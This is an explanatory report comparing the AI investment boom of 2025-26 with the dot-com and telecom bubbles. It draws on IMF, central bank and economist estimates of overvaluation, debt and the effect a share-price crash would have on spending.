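Most internet companies of the 1990s raised money by selling shares, so their failure hurt few lenders. Telecommunications companies, both new and old, instead borrowed heavily after a 1996 US law opened local telephone markets to competition. They used the money to lay fiber-optic cable for internet traffic, which they expected to grow extremely fast. Traffic grew fast, but more slowly than they had assumed. Better equipment also let each fiber carry many more signals, so capacity grew even faster than the amount of cable. Most of the fiber lay unused,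 prices collapsed, and companies could no longer pay their interest.

By 2002 the US telecom industry owed nearly $1 trillion, according to Michael Powell, then chairman of the Federal Communications Commission. That was about 9% of US GDP, though the total included the debts of established telephone companies that were in no danger. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide fiber network, went bankrupt in January 2002 with debts of $12.4 billion. WorldCom followed in July with $41 billion of debt and $107 billion of reported assets, the largest US bankruptcy up to then. WorldCom had also committed a huge accounting fraud, so bad investment was only part of the cause of its collapse.

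Edward Altman, a finance professor at New York University, calculated that 9.8% of US high-yield bonds, which riskier companies issue, defaulted in 2001 and 12.8% in 2002, a record at the time. Telecommunications companies were the largest group of defaulters. Holders of defaulted bonds recovered about 25 cents on the dollar.

Circular deals were also common during the dot-com boom. By the autumn of 2000, Lucent, a telephone equipment maker, had committed about $8 billion in loans and loan guarantees to its customers. One of them, Winstar, went bankrupt in April 2001 after Lucent refused it more money. Lucent had booked the sales and then lost much of what it had lent. Nvidia bought shares in OpenAI for the same purpose, to help a customer buy its products, but OpenAI did not have to repay the money.

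The telecommunications defaults did not cause a banking crisis. Bondholders took much of the loss, and the recession was mild. So Gourinchas's October conclusion that an AI bust need not bring down the financial system could still have been right, even though his premise that the boom was "not financed by debt" was wrong.

### Internet companies or telecommunications networks

The case for comparing AI with the internet companies is that shareholders would bear the first losses. OpenAI and Anthropic lost money and depended on money from investors, as many internet start-ups had, while the hyperscalers paid for most of their data centers from profits. Demand was also much stronger than it had been for fiber. Most of the new cable had no traffic to carry, whereas cloud companies in January 2026 were selling computing capacity about as fast as they could install it.

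But a data center is much more like a telecommunications network than like an internet company. It costs a great deal before it earns anything, and its owner has to guess future demand while several competitors do the same. Technical progress also makes old capacity less valuable, as it did with fiber. Aldasoro and colleagues observe that in the dot-com boom almost all the growth in IT investment came from companies that used the technology, while in the AI boom it came from companies that produce it. A retailer that bought computers in 1999 could at least use them, whereas a company that builds more computing capacity than its customers want is left with the surplus, as the fiber companies were.

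The AI boom could turn out worse than the dot-com boom in one respect, because AI chips may be obsolete in six years or less. Fiber from 1999 was still carrying traffic many years later, and the companies that bought it cheaply out of bankruptcy did well from it. Lenders who took over a failed data center would get a useful building and power supply, but the chips inside could be worth very little.

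The telecommunications networks are the closer parallel to the data centers, but in January 2026 most of the data centers' owners were financially far stronger than the telecommunications companies had been. Meta's debt was larger in dollars than WorldCom's when WorldCom failed, but six months of Meta's operating cash flow would have covered it. Oracle looked more like a telecommunications company of 2000, because it was borrowing to build for a customer that had not yet earned the money to pay.

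The AI developers were harder to compare with dot-com companies. In their January blog post, Gourinchas and Adrian warned that the debts of unlisted AI companies "could have consequences that were not seen during the dot-com era". The IMF's point about unlisted companies is a good one, although as a statement about debt in general it overlooks WorldCom and Global Crossing. The big telecommunications borrowers were listed and had to publish accounts, even if WorldCom's were false. OpenAI published none, although a large part of the AI industry's borrowing depended on its ability to pay.

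## What a fall in share prices could have done to the economy

Far more people owned shares than had lent money to build data centers, so a fall in share prices could have hurt the economy even if Oracle and OpenAI had kept paying their bills. In January 2026, Gourinchas and Adrian put the potential overvaluation at only about half the dot-com figure, but wrote that the world economy's vulnerability to a fall in technology shares "may be substantial".

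### The IMF's four reasons

Gourinchas explained this vulnerability twice on January 19, in the IMF blog post with Adrian and in his opening remarks in Brussels, which the IMF transcript records. He gave three reasons each time, two of which were the same.

| Reason | Blog post | Press conference |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow group of AI shares drove the index | Yes | No |
| Important AI companies were unlisted and borrowing | Yes | Yes |
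| US shares were worth more relative to output | Yes | Yes |
| Foreigners held more US shares | Only later, as a way for a downturn to spread | Yes |

Of the four, the narrow group of shares contrasts least with the dot-com boom, because technology's weight in the S&P 500 was about the same in both booms. It matters more for how a fall could start. If the Magnificent Seven, which made up a third of the index, had lost 40% of their value while every other share price stayed the same, the index would have fallen by 13%.

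Of these reasons, borrowing by unlisted companies is the hardest to quantify, and the IMF didn't try to. Lenders to those companies could lose money before any share index moved.

### How much wealth a fall would destroy

The third reason is that the wealth a fall destroys, as a share of GDP, equals the percentage fall multiplied by the ratio of market capitalization to GDP. The table shows the result for Gourinchas and Adrian's two ratios and for the rough estimate of the ratio at the dot-com peak.

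| Market capitalization to GDP | Loss from a 20% fall | Fall that destroys 26% of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 132% (2001) | 26% of GDP | 20% |
| about 180% (early 2000) | 36% of GDP | 15% |
| 226% (January 2026) | 45% of GDP | 12% |

A 12% fall in share prices in January 2026 would have destroyed as much wealth, relative to the economy, as a 20% fall in 2001. The dot-com peak is a fairer benchmark, and a fall in January 2026 would have destroyed about a quarter more wealth, relative to the economy, than the same percentage fall from that peak. A 39% fall from the January level would therefore have matched the relative loss of wealth from the 49% fall that followed March 2000.

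The market was also larger relative to GDP in January 2026 than at the dot-com peak, so an overvaluation about half as large implied more than half the loss. If shares were 20% overvalued at the dot-com peak, a return to fair value meant a 17% fall and a loss equal to about 30% of GDP. If they were 10% overvalued in January 2026, it would have meant a 9% fall and a loss equal to about 21% of GDP, or about two thirds as much.

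### How much less households would spend

Households spend only a few cents a year out of each dollar of wealth, though economists disagree about how many. A loss of share value equal to 45% of GDP therefore reduces output by far less than 45%.

Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek (2021), in *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy*, estimated 3.2 cents by comparing local labor markets in the United States. When share prices rise nationally, places whose residents own more shares gain more wealth. Employment and payrolls in those places rose in industries that serve local customers, but not in industries that sell elsewhere. This suggests residents were spending their gains, because good news about the economy in general would have helped both kinds of industry.

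*Wealth Heterogeneity and Consumer Spending*, a Federal Reserve note by Beach, Gamber and Moran (2025), gives a much lower estimate from national data. It finds that households spend slightly more than 1 cent of each extra dollar of share wealth, compared with about 5 cents for housing wealth. Who owns the wealth explains much of the gap. The highest-income fifth of households spent 0.8 cents of each extra dollar of wealth, and everyone else spent 7.5 cents. If the top fifth own 70% of all wealth, the average is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 7.5 = 2.8 cents. If they own 90% of shares, the same formula gives about 1.5 cents for shares.

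At the other end, Oxford Economics' *US Wealth effects are a major swing factor for the consumer outlook* (2026) puts the response at 4 cents.

These estimates apply to the shares that American households own, which are worth less than the whole market. Households held about $51 trillion in shares and mutual funds in mid-2025, according to Econbrowser's *What If?*, so a 20% fall would have cost them about $10.2 trillion.

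| Spending response per dollar of shares | Lost spending per year after a 20% fall | Share of 2025 GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent (Beach and colleagues) | $102 billion | 0.3% |
| 3.2 cents (Chodorow-Reich and colleagues) | $326 billion | 1.1% |
| 4 cents (Oxford Economics) | $408 billion | 1.3% |

Share prices rose further in the second half of 2025, so the figures for January 2026 would be somewhat higher. The figures here also include only the first round of lost spending. When people eat out less, restaurant workers lose income and spend less too. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues allow for this and find that a 20% rise in share prices increases the country's total wage bill by at least 1.7%, unless the central bank counteracts it. A 20% fall should have roughly the opposite effect, if households respond to losses as they do to gains.

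At the end of 2026, economists still disagreed about whether yearly spending falls by 1 cent or 3 cents for each dollar of wealth lost. In *Mysteries of the AI Bubble*, Baker (2026) calculated that a 30% fall in share prices would destroy $24 trillion of wealth and, at 3 cents, reduce yearly spending by $720 billion, a little over 2% of GDP. The economist Jason Furman objected that 1 cent fitted the period since the pandemic better, because consumption was not especially high as a share of GDP even though share prices had soared for years. Baker replied that people may have put their gains into buying and running homes, much of which the national accounts do not count directly as consumption.

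Baker's $720 billion is too high in any case. A 30% fall that destroys $24 trillion implies a market worth $80 trillion, which must include shares that foreigners own. According to Econbrowser, Gita Gopinath, Gourinchas's predecessor as IMF chief economist, probably also counted foreign-held shares in an estimate of wealth losses. The local comparison is better evidence of cause and effect than a national average, but it may be out of date if the AI boom's gains went mainly to people who were already rich. A fall in spending of between 1 and 3 cents per dollar of lost wealth seems most likely.

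### Whether the United States would have gone into recession

In the October 2025 WEO, IMF staff treated US growth below 0.8% in 2026 as consistent with a shallow recession, and put the probability of growth that low, from all causes, at about 30%. The January forecast for 2026 was 2.4%, so growth would have fallen to that rough threshold only if the economy had lost about 1.6% of GDP within the year.

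Even at 4 cents per dollar of lost stock wealth, a 20% fall would have reduced spending by 1.3% of GDP. Households also adjust slowly, so only part of that reduction would have come in the first year. A 20% fall would probably not have caused a recession on its own, but a fall like the one after March 2000 might have. At 3.2 cents, a 50% fall would have reduced yearly spending by about $820 billion, or 2.7% of GDP. In the Atlanta Fed study *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*, Mitra and Rapach (2026) considered falls of 25%, 35% and 50% and projected "substantive declines" in consumption.

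Lower AI investment would have added to the damage, but by less than the drop in spending, because American companies import much of their computer equipment. If a company cancels $100 of servers and $60 of that would have been imported, US output initially falls by $40. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) concludes that the falls in investment and imports could nearly cancel out, leaving lower household wealth as the main way a fall in share prices would hurt the economy. Because consumption was growing by 2.5% a year, the post argues, the wealth effect alone would not make GDP shrink. It adds that disorderly markets would create uncertainty, which also reduces spending.

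Growth could have slowed even if share prices had only stopped rising, because the support that rising wealth gave to consumption would have faded. In a Banque de France study, *Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?*, Bigot and Espic (2026) attributed about half of the 2.1% growth in US consumption in 2025 to rising household wealth. The research firm Pantheon Macroeconomics estimated that households' holdings of Magnificent Seven shares alone had gained $3.8 trillion in 2025, which added 0.4 percentage points to consumption growth in the fourth quarter and 0.3 points to GDP growth (reported in Fortune, 2026).

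Bigot and Espic's estimate may be too high. They fitted their model to data from 1990 to 2019, so it assumes that households still respond to wealth as they did then. Beach and colleagues found that the response to wealth of all kinds had weakened, from 3.3 cents of spending per dollar before 2012 to 2.7 cents afterwards. But households also had much more to lose, because equity values had more than doubled relative to income since 2010, according to the BIS's *Progress and peril*. If the response to share wealth also fell by a fifth while the value of shares doubled relative to income, the same percentage fall in share prices would reduce spending by about 60% more than before.

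Households were also more exposed to share prices than in the dot-com boom. An Economist article in The Nightly, *How AI setback, high valuations, falling stocks, weak consumer demand could spark global recession*, puts shares at 21% of US household wealth, about a quarter more than at the dot-com peak. Bigot and Espic give nearly 40% for 2025, compared with 15% in France. The two US figures probably differ because only one includes shares held through funds and pensions.

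### Losses outside the United States

Foreign ownership would have shifted some of the harm from American households to other countries. The US stock market was worth about $70 trillion in January 2026, so a 20% fall would have erased about $14 trillion, of which American households would have lost roughly $10 trillion. Pension funds and other institutions would have lost part of the other $4 trillion or so, and foreign investors much of the rest.

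Gourinchas and Adrian expected those losses to reduce consumption abroad. They added that countries with little exposure to technology, including many poor and heavily indebted ones, would still sell fewer exports and pay more to borrow. Asian chip and equipment makers would have suffered more directly. When a data center is canceled, the fall in imports cushions US output but reduces these companies' sales.

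### The October 2025 scenario

Gourinchas took his estimate for the world economy from an exercise in the October 2025 WEO. In Brussels he said that a moderate correction in AI shares, "coupled with tighter financial conditions", could reduce global output by 0.4% in 2026. That would have lowered growth in the January forecast from 3.3% to 2.9%. The 0.4% figure was the best the IMF had before it published new scenarios in October 2026, but it is a poor estimate of what an AI crash would do.

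IMF staff estimated the effects with the Global Integrated Monetary and Fiscal model, which simulates the world economy in ten regions. In the model, central banks change interest rates as inflation and output change, most exchange rates float, and government budgets respond automatically, for example when tax revenue falls in a downturn. Staff fed in several bad developments one after another and measured how far each moved GDP from the baseline.

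| Layer of the October 2025 downside scenario | Effect on world GDP in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Higher US tariffs and disrupted supply chains | −0.3% |
| Higher inflation expectations | −0.3% |
| Higher government bond yields and tighter financial conditions | −0.6% |
| Lower foreign demand for US assets | close to zero, judging by the total |
| Total | −1.2% |

AI shares are a factor in only part of the third layer. Staff assumed that in 2026 corporate spreads, the extra interest companies pay over governments to borrow, would rise by half a percentage point in advanced economies and China and by a full point in other emerging markets. They added "a modest decline in equity prices in the US", which they attributed only partly to AI shares. They assumed that both the higher spreads and the lower equity prices would last two years. The layer also includes a rise of one percentage point in the cost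 of long-term government borrowing, lasting ten years, in every region except China.

This layer works mainly by raising the cost of borrowing. A factory that will return 7% a year is worth building with a loan at 6% but not at 7.5%, so companies cancel projects when spreads and yields rise. Global investment falls by 3% in 2026 in this layer. Lower share prices also reduce household spending.

The October text gives only the combined effect of 0.6% for this layer. The 0.4% that the IMF used in January is presumably the part due to tighter financial conditions, which would leave about 0.2% for government borrowing costs. IMF staff didn't report how much of the 0.4% comes from AI shares or how large a "modest decline" was.

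A rough calculation suggests that the fall in share prices explains only a minor part of the 0.4% loss of world output. If US shares fell by 10%, American households would lose about $5.1 trillion. At 3.2 cents per dollar lost, they would cut their yearly spending by about $160 billion, or a little over 0.1% of world output. The calculation leaves out foreign shareholders and the effect of lower share prices on investment, so the true effect could be larger. But most of the 0.4% probably comes from higher borrowing costs around the world, which could have many causes besides AI.

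The 0.4% reduction in global growth in the IMF's January update cannot all be attributed to AI shares, because the AI correction in that scenario is "part of a general tightening of financial conditions". But the figure also understates what a severe AI crash could do, because the scenario assumes only a mild fall in share prices and no collapse in AI investment. In such a collapse, according to the update, technology companies would build much less and other companies would spend less on adopting AI. Workers and capital would have to move to other industries, which is slow and expensive.

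The IMF called the effect on growth "highly uncertain" and said it depended on how financial conditions reacted. Gourinchas and Adrian wrote that losses would be larger if investment fell more sharply, share prices dropped further or productivity fell short of expectations. They said the United States and Asia would bear most of the losses.

### What the IMF expected if AI succeeded

The IMF also estimated the gains if AI raised productivity sooner than its baseline assumed. Global growth could be up to 0.3 percentage points higher in 2026, and between 0.1 and 0.8 points a year higher in the medium term, depending on how quickly companies adopted AI and how well countries had prepared for it. Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, had already given the same medium-term range in October, calling it significant for a world "stuck at around 3 percent growth" (CCTV+, 2025).

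The 0.3% figure comes from a second scenario in the October WEO. Staff assumed somewhat more investment in AI equipment and software, especially in the United States and China, and a gradual 0.8% rise in productivity over ten years. That is about 0.08% a year, near the bottom of the medium-term range, and staff said it was at the lower end of existing estimates. Gourinchas put the near-term gain at 0.4% in his foreword to the same WEO, but by January he used 0.3%.

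The medium-term range is wide. An extra 0.1 points a year would make the world economy about 1% larger after ten years, and an extra 0.8 points would make it about 8% larger. The IMF did not say which was more likely.

The upside of 0.3 and the downside of 0.4 are not directly comparable, because the upside scenario isolates AI, while the downside figure combines a mild fall in AI shares with a worldwide rise in borrowing costs. US productivity kept rising after the dot-com crash, and AI could likewise make the economy more productive even if AI shares crashed.

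### The IMF's policy advice

In Brussels, Gourinchas summed up his advice as "vigilance, preparation, and agility". Vigilance meant watching for debt and for weaknesses at lenders other than banks. He and Adrian wanted countries to keep lending standards strict, follow the international rules on how much capital and cash banks must hold, and have emergency plans ready.

Preparing meant reducing government deficits so that countries could afford to respond to a crisis. The IMF estimated that weaker budget discipline since the pandemic had added 2% to 8% of GDP to public debt in advanced economies. The January update advised governments to let tax revenue fall and benefit payments rise automatically if demand fell. It recommended limiting any further help to the people and companies that the downturn hurt most, and setting an end date for that help.

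Gourinchas argued that central banks had to be ready to raise or cut interest rates. If the boom continued, it could raise the neutral interest rate, the rate that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy, and central banks would have to raise rates. If share prices crashed, central banks should cut rates quickly. He insisted on central bank independence because the public is more likely to trust that a sudden cut won't lead to lasting inflation if politicians did not order it.

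The Federal Reserve had less room to cut interest rates than in the dot-com crash, when it lowered its rate by 4.75 percentage points. The IMF's October World Economic Outlook assumed that three-month US government yields would average 3.7% in 2026, so a cut of the same size would have required negative rates. The IMF also expected tariffs to keep US inflation above the 2% target until 2027, which could have made the Federal Reserve slower to cut.

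## How other economists, central banks and investors judged the comparison

In most outside assessments based on forecast earnings, shares were cheaper than at the dot-com peak, as Gourinchas had said. Economists and investors disagreed about whether forecast earnings were the right measure, whether the companies' accounts gave a fair picture, and how much harm a crash would do.

Most of the best-known assessments came before Gourinchas's January remark, and those made within days of it, at Davos and by the American investment firm GMO, were not replies to him. These independent assessments are a useful check on his conclusion, but they don't test the IMF's estimate that overvaluation was about half the dot-com figure.

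### Whether earnings made this boom different

On October 29, 2025, a reporter asked Jerome Powell, who then chaired the Federal Reserve, what the 1990s could teach the Federal Reserve about a sudden fall in technology investment. According to Fortune (2025), Powell answered that the highly valued companies of the AI boom "actually have earnings". In a rough transcript by the news service MNI (2025), he calls the dot-com companies "ideas rather than companies".

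Powell's remark gives little support to the view that share prices were reasonable, because he was comparing companies, not their share prices. At the same press conference he declined to say whether shares were overvalued, because he did not think it was the Federal Reserve's job to judge any single asset price. A CNBC story from earlier that month, reprinted by Ammon News as *‘Buckle up’*, had counted him among those warning of a correction.

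Peter Oppenheimer, chief global equity strategist at Goldman Sachs, argued in *Why Global Stocks Are Not Yet in a Bubble* (2025) that technology shares had risen because profits had grown, and that established companies led the boom and paid for most of their investment from their own cash flow. He judged valuations "not yet at levels consistent with historical bubbles", which is close to the wording Gourinchas used three months later. He also saw signs of excess, including an average first-day gain of 30% for newly listed US shares, the highest since the late 1990s.

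Jon Gray, the president of the investment firm Blackstone, compared the leading companies of the two booms. He conceded that valuations were "full" but pointed out that Cisco had traded at 130 times earnings in 2000 (quoted in Erlichman, 2025, *9 reasons why we're not in an AI bubble yet*). Nvidia's ratio at the end of 2025 was less than a third of that.

The best reply to all three is that earnings were also strong in 2000. Jeremy Grantham, who co-founded GMO and has spent much of his career warning about bubbles, argues in *Valuing AI* (2026) that investors pay the highest multiples when profits are at their highest, although profits tend to fall back. He writes that investors paid 7.5 times depressed earnings in December 1974 and 35 times record earnings in March 2000. When profits and multiples fall together, as they did for Cisco, shareholders lose much more than they would from a lower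 multiple alone.

Gopinath, the former IMF chief economist, made a different objection in a podcast that the World Economic Forum (2026) recorded at Davos. She expected the technology to be "great" but found it hard to see how all the AI companies could earn enough to justify their valuations in such a competitive industry. Each company's share price may be defensible on its own, but if several depend on winning the same customers, some must be too high.

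These replies weaken the claim that profits protect shareholders, but not the narrower claim that investors were paying less for each dollar of profit than in 2000. Whether that made shares reasonably priced depended on the earnings forecasts. The Bank of England staff analysis *All chips in!* (2025) cites Bank of Italy research that found AI companies' valuations justifiable if the expected earnings growth arrives. Oppenheimer himself named disappointing earnings as the biggest risk.

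### Whether valuations were already near dot-com levels

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the British financial system, found that US share valuations were close to dot-com levels on one measure but lower on another. According to the *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 2 October 2025* (2025), the earnings yield implied by CAPE was "comparable to the peak of the dot com bubble". A CAPE of 40 implies an earnings yield of 2.5%, and the record CAPE of about 44 implies 2.3%. But the S&P 500's forward price-earnings ratio, which the committee put at 25, was still below its dot-com level.

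Forward ratios from different providers can't safely be compared across the two booms. The committee's figure of 25 is close to the 25.2 that J.P. Morgan Asset Management gives for the peak in March 2000, but the committee was presumably using a series with a higher figure for 2000 as well, so the match doesn't show that the AI boom had caught up. FactSet put the ratio at 22 at the end of 2025, and the Bank's staff gave 19 in October, probably for the median company.

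The Bank's warnings later turned more toward debt and the wider economy. In December the Bank of England (2025) called the AI sector "a particular hot spot" and highlighted the role of debt. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) warned that the economic shock from the war in the Middle East was likely to interact with high share prices and weaknesses in private credit. Central Banking's *BoE* reported that the committee had named a fall in AI-related shares as one of three main risks to stability, alongside government debt and private credit. The committee has to consider unlikely events that would be very damaging, so these warnings were not predictions of a crash.

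Grantham was much more certain that the market was in a bubble. So was Edward Chancellor, a historian of financial manias who wrote the second part of the essay. Chancellor put CAPE at 40, against an average of 17.6 since 1880, and said it had been higher only at the peak of the dot-com boom. But he and the Bank's staff both used data from the Yale economist Robert Shiller, so their CAPE figures should count as one piece of evidence.

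GMO calls any asset a bubble when its inflation-adjusted price is at least two standard deviations above its long-term trend, a definition that does not use earnings. If deviations from the trend followed a bell curve, this would be true about 2% of the time. GMO has studied more than 300 such episodes. According to Grantham, prices in large developed stock markets had always fallen back to the old trend after a bubble, until the US market peaked in December 2021. The S&P 500 then fell by 25%, but it recovered after ChatGPT appeared, without having returned to the trend.

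That exception is a serious problem for the definition. In January 2026 the S&P 500 was about 44% above its January 2022 level, so an investor who sold near the 2021 peak and stayed out missed a large gain. Investors also can't tell a mania from a lasting rise in profits by the trend in prices.

GMO judged the dot-com boom well. In January 2000 it forecast that US shares would lose 1.9% a year after inflation over the next ten years, assuming that valuations and profit margins would both return to their averages. Shares lost 3.5% a year, or about 30% in total. But profit margins have widened in the quarter-century since, so the half of the method that assumes they will fall back has worked badly.

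Grantham also conceded that the usual signs of a market top were missing in January 2026. The most speculative shares had not collapsed, and shares of solid companies had not pulled ahead of the rest. His view on timing was therefore closer to Gourinchas's "not yet" than his use of the word "bubble" suggests.

The BIS found that US shares and gold were both rising in ways typical of past bubbles, and were doing so together for the first time in at least 50 years, according to the World Economic Forum's *Chief Economists' Outlook* (2026). Gold produces no income and has no obvious link to AI, so the joint rise is a reason to suspect that something besides expected AI profits was lifting share prices. It could also be a coincidence, since central banks were buying gold and nervous investors wanted a safe asset.

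### Whether a crash would do more damage than in 2000

In *Gita Gopinath on the crash that could torch $35trn of wealth*, written for The Economist, Gopinath (2025) made the best-known estimate of what a crash would cost. She calculated that a fall on the scale of the dot-com crash would cost American households more than $20 trillion, or about 70% of US GDP, and foreign investors more than $15 trillion, or about 20% of GDP outside the United States. US consumption growth would drop by 3.5 percentage points and US GDP growth by two points, not counting any fall in investment.

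The total of $35 trillion is plausible, because it is half the value of the US stock market in January 2026. Only the $20 trillion lost by US households should be used to calculate the effect on American spending, though. Consumption is a little over two thirds of US GDP, so a 3.5% drop in consumption is about $700 billion a year, or roughly 3.5 cents for each dollar that households lose. That is near the top of the 1 to 4 cents found in other research. At 1 cent, the same crash would reduce spending by $200 billion, or 0.7% of GDP.

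Gopinath also wrote that the losses would be several times larger than in the early 2000s. That is true in dollars, but relative to GDP, a fall of the same percentage would destroy only about a quarter more wealth than it would have at the dot-com peak.

Gopinath (2026) later raised her estimate of the damage. In *The Third Wave*, a lecture at an Atlanta Fed conference in May, she put the loss at 2.5 percentage points of US GDP, enough for the loss of wealth alone to cause a recession. She attributed the size of the effect partly to the growing number of households that own shares.

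In the same lecture she put foreign holdings of US equities at $41 trillion, or 44% of GDP outside the United States, compared with about 20% before the 2008 financial crisis. That seems too high, because the US stock market was worth some $70 trillion and American households owned well over half of it. The figure probably includes foreign companies' stakes in their own American subsidiaries. A foreign carmaker is unlikely to cut its spending just because the estimated value of its American factories has fallen, so $41 trillion overstates how exposed other countries were to a crash.

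In 2025, foreigners' claims on the United States exceeded American claims on other countries by 90% of US GDP. Gopinath attributes about 40 percentage points of that to changes in the value of what each side owned, mainly the rise in US share prices. A crash would reduce what the United States owes the rest of the world because foreigners' US shares would be worth less.

Two other estimates of the damage were lower. The Economist, in an article carried by The Nightly, calculated that a crash like the dot-com one would reduce households' net worth by 8% and their spending by 1.6% of GDP. Josh Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, considered a smaller fall. He estimated that households would lose about $10 trillion if lower share prices reduced the market's price-earnings ratio from 40 to 30. Relative to the size of the economy, that is half what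 they lost when house prices and then share prices collapsed between 2006 and 2009.

| Estimate | Loss of US household wealth | Spending cut per dollar lost | Effect on the US economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopinath, October 2025 | over $20 trillion | about 3.5 cents (implied) | GDP growth lower by 2 points |
| The Economist | 8% of net worth | not given | spending lower by 1.6% of GDP |
| Bivens | about $10 trillion | about 2 cents | spending lower by about 0.7% of GDP (implied) |

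Gopinath and Bivens disagree less than these results suggest, because they assumed crashes of different sizes. If households cut spending by 2 cents for each dollar of wealth lost, as Bivens assumed, Gopinath's $20 trillion loss would reduce spending by $400 billion, or 1.3% of GDP. The assumed size of the crash explains slightly more of the gap between their results than the assumed response of households.

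They also agreed that a crash would be less dangerous than the one in 2008. Bivens pointed out that people cut their spending two or three times as much for each dollar they lose in housing wealth as for each dollar they lose in shares. Gopinath noted that household debt had fallen from 97% of GDP in 2007 to 67%, and that banks were much stronger. She was less sure about hedge funds and other non-banks, and about US government bonds. Investors usually buy those bonds when share prices crash. But federal debt had risen from about 40% of GDP before the 2008 crisis to 108%, and nobody knew what would happen if investors stopped regarding the bonds as safe.

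Gopinath named a possible trigger: an unexpected rise in inflation that forced the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates, as it had before the dot-com crash. Powell had said in October that data center spending was not especially sensitive to interest rates. Both could be right, because higher rates can bring down share prices even if no company cancels a data center.

### Whether accounting and financing hid the problem

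Chancellor supported Burry's charge that the hyperscalers were depreciating their chips too slowly. In his essay with Grantham, he notes that Meta, Google and Microsoft assumed in 2020 that their servers would last three years, but by 2025 assumed about twice that. He treats the change as part of the "bezzle", the economist J. K. Galbraith's word for undiscovered embezzlement, which Chancellor extends to dubious but legal accounting. The rental prices of older chips were the best evidence against the charge.

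Chancellor also cited a Reuters report that yearly borrowing tied to AI had almost quadrupled in two years, to $625 billion in 2025. The BIS put 2025 bond sales by the five largest hyperscalers at just over $100 billion. Both figures can be right if most of the $625 billion went to other borrowers or took other forms, such as private loans and securities backed by data center rents. Oracle was under the most visible strain. The yearly cost of insuring its debt against default rose from 0.4% of the insured amount in September 2025 to 1.4% in December.

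The usual response to concerns about AI debt was that most of the big borrowers could afford it. The investment manager Capital Group reported that AI-related debt issuance had risen by 112% in 2025, but described the borrowers as high-quality companies that made up only a very small part of the investment-grade bond market. This argument is good for Meta or Alphabet but much weaker for developers and data center companies without a strong credit rating.

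Bank of England staff took a position between Gourinchas's October and January views. They wrote that the boom had mainly involved shares until 2025, so a fall in prices would not necessarily do severe damage to the financial system, but that the risk would grow as companies borrowed more. They cited a Morgan Stanley estimate that companies would spend $2.9 trillion on AI infrastructure from 2025 to 2028 and raise $1.5 trillion of it from outside, including $800 billion from private credit.

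The staff added that a boom in shares can contain hidden borrowing even when the companies owe little. Archegos, a private investment firm, had bet heavily on several technology companies without owning the shares, through contracts in which banks paid it any gains and charged it for any losses. When prices fell in March 2021, Archegos could not pay, and the banks lost money. Gourinchas's October argument was only about how AI companies paid for their investments, so it left out investors who borrow to buy those companies' shares.

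Some investors worried more about AI companies' financing than their share prices. Joost van Leenders, a strategist at the Dutch asset manager Van Lanschot Kempen, told CNBC in October that the big technology companies' valuations were "not excessive" relative to forward earnings, according to Ammon News. But he saw a sign of a bubble in the way AI companies were financing one another, and guessed that the boom was in the third of five stages.

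### Whether "bubble" was the right word

Several people who rejected the word "bubble" still thought prices could crash. According to the standfirst of the Financial Times' *The AI boom is not a bubble*, published on December 29, 2025, valuations may be "spectacular" and a bust could come, but there is no mania or irrationality. That definition of a bubble depends on what investors are thinking, whereas GMO's depends only on the price.

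A share price can crash even if investors were rational. Suppose a company has a one-in-five chance of being worth $500 a share and will otherwise be worth $50. A fair price is 0.2 × $500 + 0.8 × $50 = $140. Four times out of five, the share then loses 64% of its value, although the investors who paid $140 made no mistake. This defense of high prices is hard to test because nobody can observe the odds. If investors paid $280 because they believed the chance of success was just over one in two, an outsider could not prove them wrong beforehand.

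Mary Daly, the president of the San Francisco Fed, cautioned against "thinking all bubbles are financial" and said she saw few signs of a financial one, according to Axios' *This central bank says what the Federal Reserve won't* (2025). Presumably she meant that companies can overinvest in a technology without endangering the financial system. Axios contrasted her with the IMF's Georgieva, who had just said that valuations were "heading toward levels we saw" in the internet boom.

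Goldman Sachs's chief executive, David Solomon, thought AI might be a bubble and said it was "not different" from earlier manias, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Goldman Sachs’ David Solomon on whether AI is a bubble*. Less than three weeks later, Oppenheimer's research for the bank emphasized the differences. In the two weeks after Gourinchas's remark, Crédit Agricole's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) warned of a growing risk that a bubble would burst suddenly, and Haver Analytics' *Are We In An AI Bubble?* (2026) suggested that the boom might continue.

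### The chief economists' survey and Davos

The World Economic Forum, which organizes the yearly meeting at Davos, surveyed chief economists between November 19 and December 3, 2025, and published the results on January 16, 2026, three days before Gourinchas's remark. It received 36 responses from a group that includes economists at banks, international organizations and companies such as Google and Microsoft. Gourinchas belonged to the group, but the Forum doesn't say who answered.

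| US AI-related shares | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Expected a fall in the year ahead | 52%, including 9% who expected a significant one |
| Expected no change | 9% |
| Expected a rise | 40% |
| Thought a significant fall would have widespread effects on the world economy | 74% |
| Thought the effects would be short-lived | 59% |

The survey's percentages match 35 answers, of which 18 predicted a fall and 17 did not, so one different answer could have reversed the majority. The survey did not ask whether shares were overvalued or how they compared with those of 2000. An economist who thought prices were too high but would keep rising for another year would have answered "increase".

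The answers about consequences were clearer. About three quarters of respondents thought that a big fall in US AI shares would have widespread effects, while only 11% thought this of a fall in Chinese AI shares. This is consistent with Gourinchas's view that even a smaller correction could do harm. But few expected such a fall to set off a financial crisis. Only 14% thought a banking crisis in the advanced economies was likely in the year ahead, and 20% thought the same of a corporate debt crisis.

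At Davos, in the week of Gourinchas's remark, the discussion of AI was as much about debt as about share prices. In a summary for the World Economic Forum, Letzing and Shine (2026) quote Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, as saying that AI developments were "not primarily financed by debt at the moment", which was true of the largest companies taken together. Gilles Moëc, chief economist of the insurer AXA, said the technology industry was moving from its own earnings to borrowing, although its debt was still very low. Gourinchas gave almost the same view in Brussels that week.

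Jianguang Shen, chief economist of the Chinese online retailer JD.com, agreed that a burst AI bubble would be a key risk to the world, but said people had warned of one a year earlier and it hadn't happened. This is weak reassurance, because Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, asked about "irrational exuberance" in December 1996, more than three years before the dot-com peak.

### Disagreements about facts and about measures

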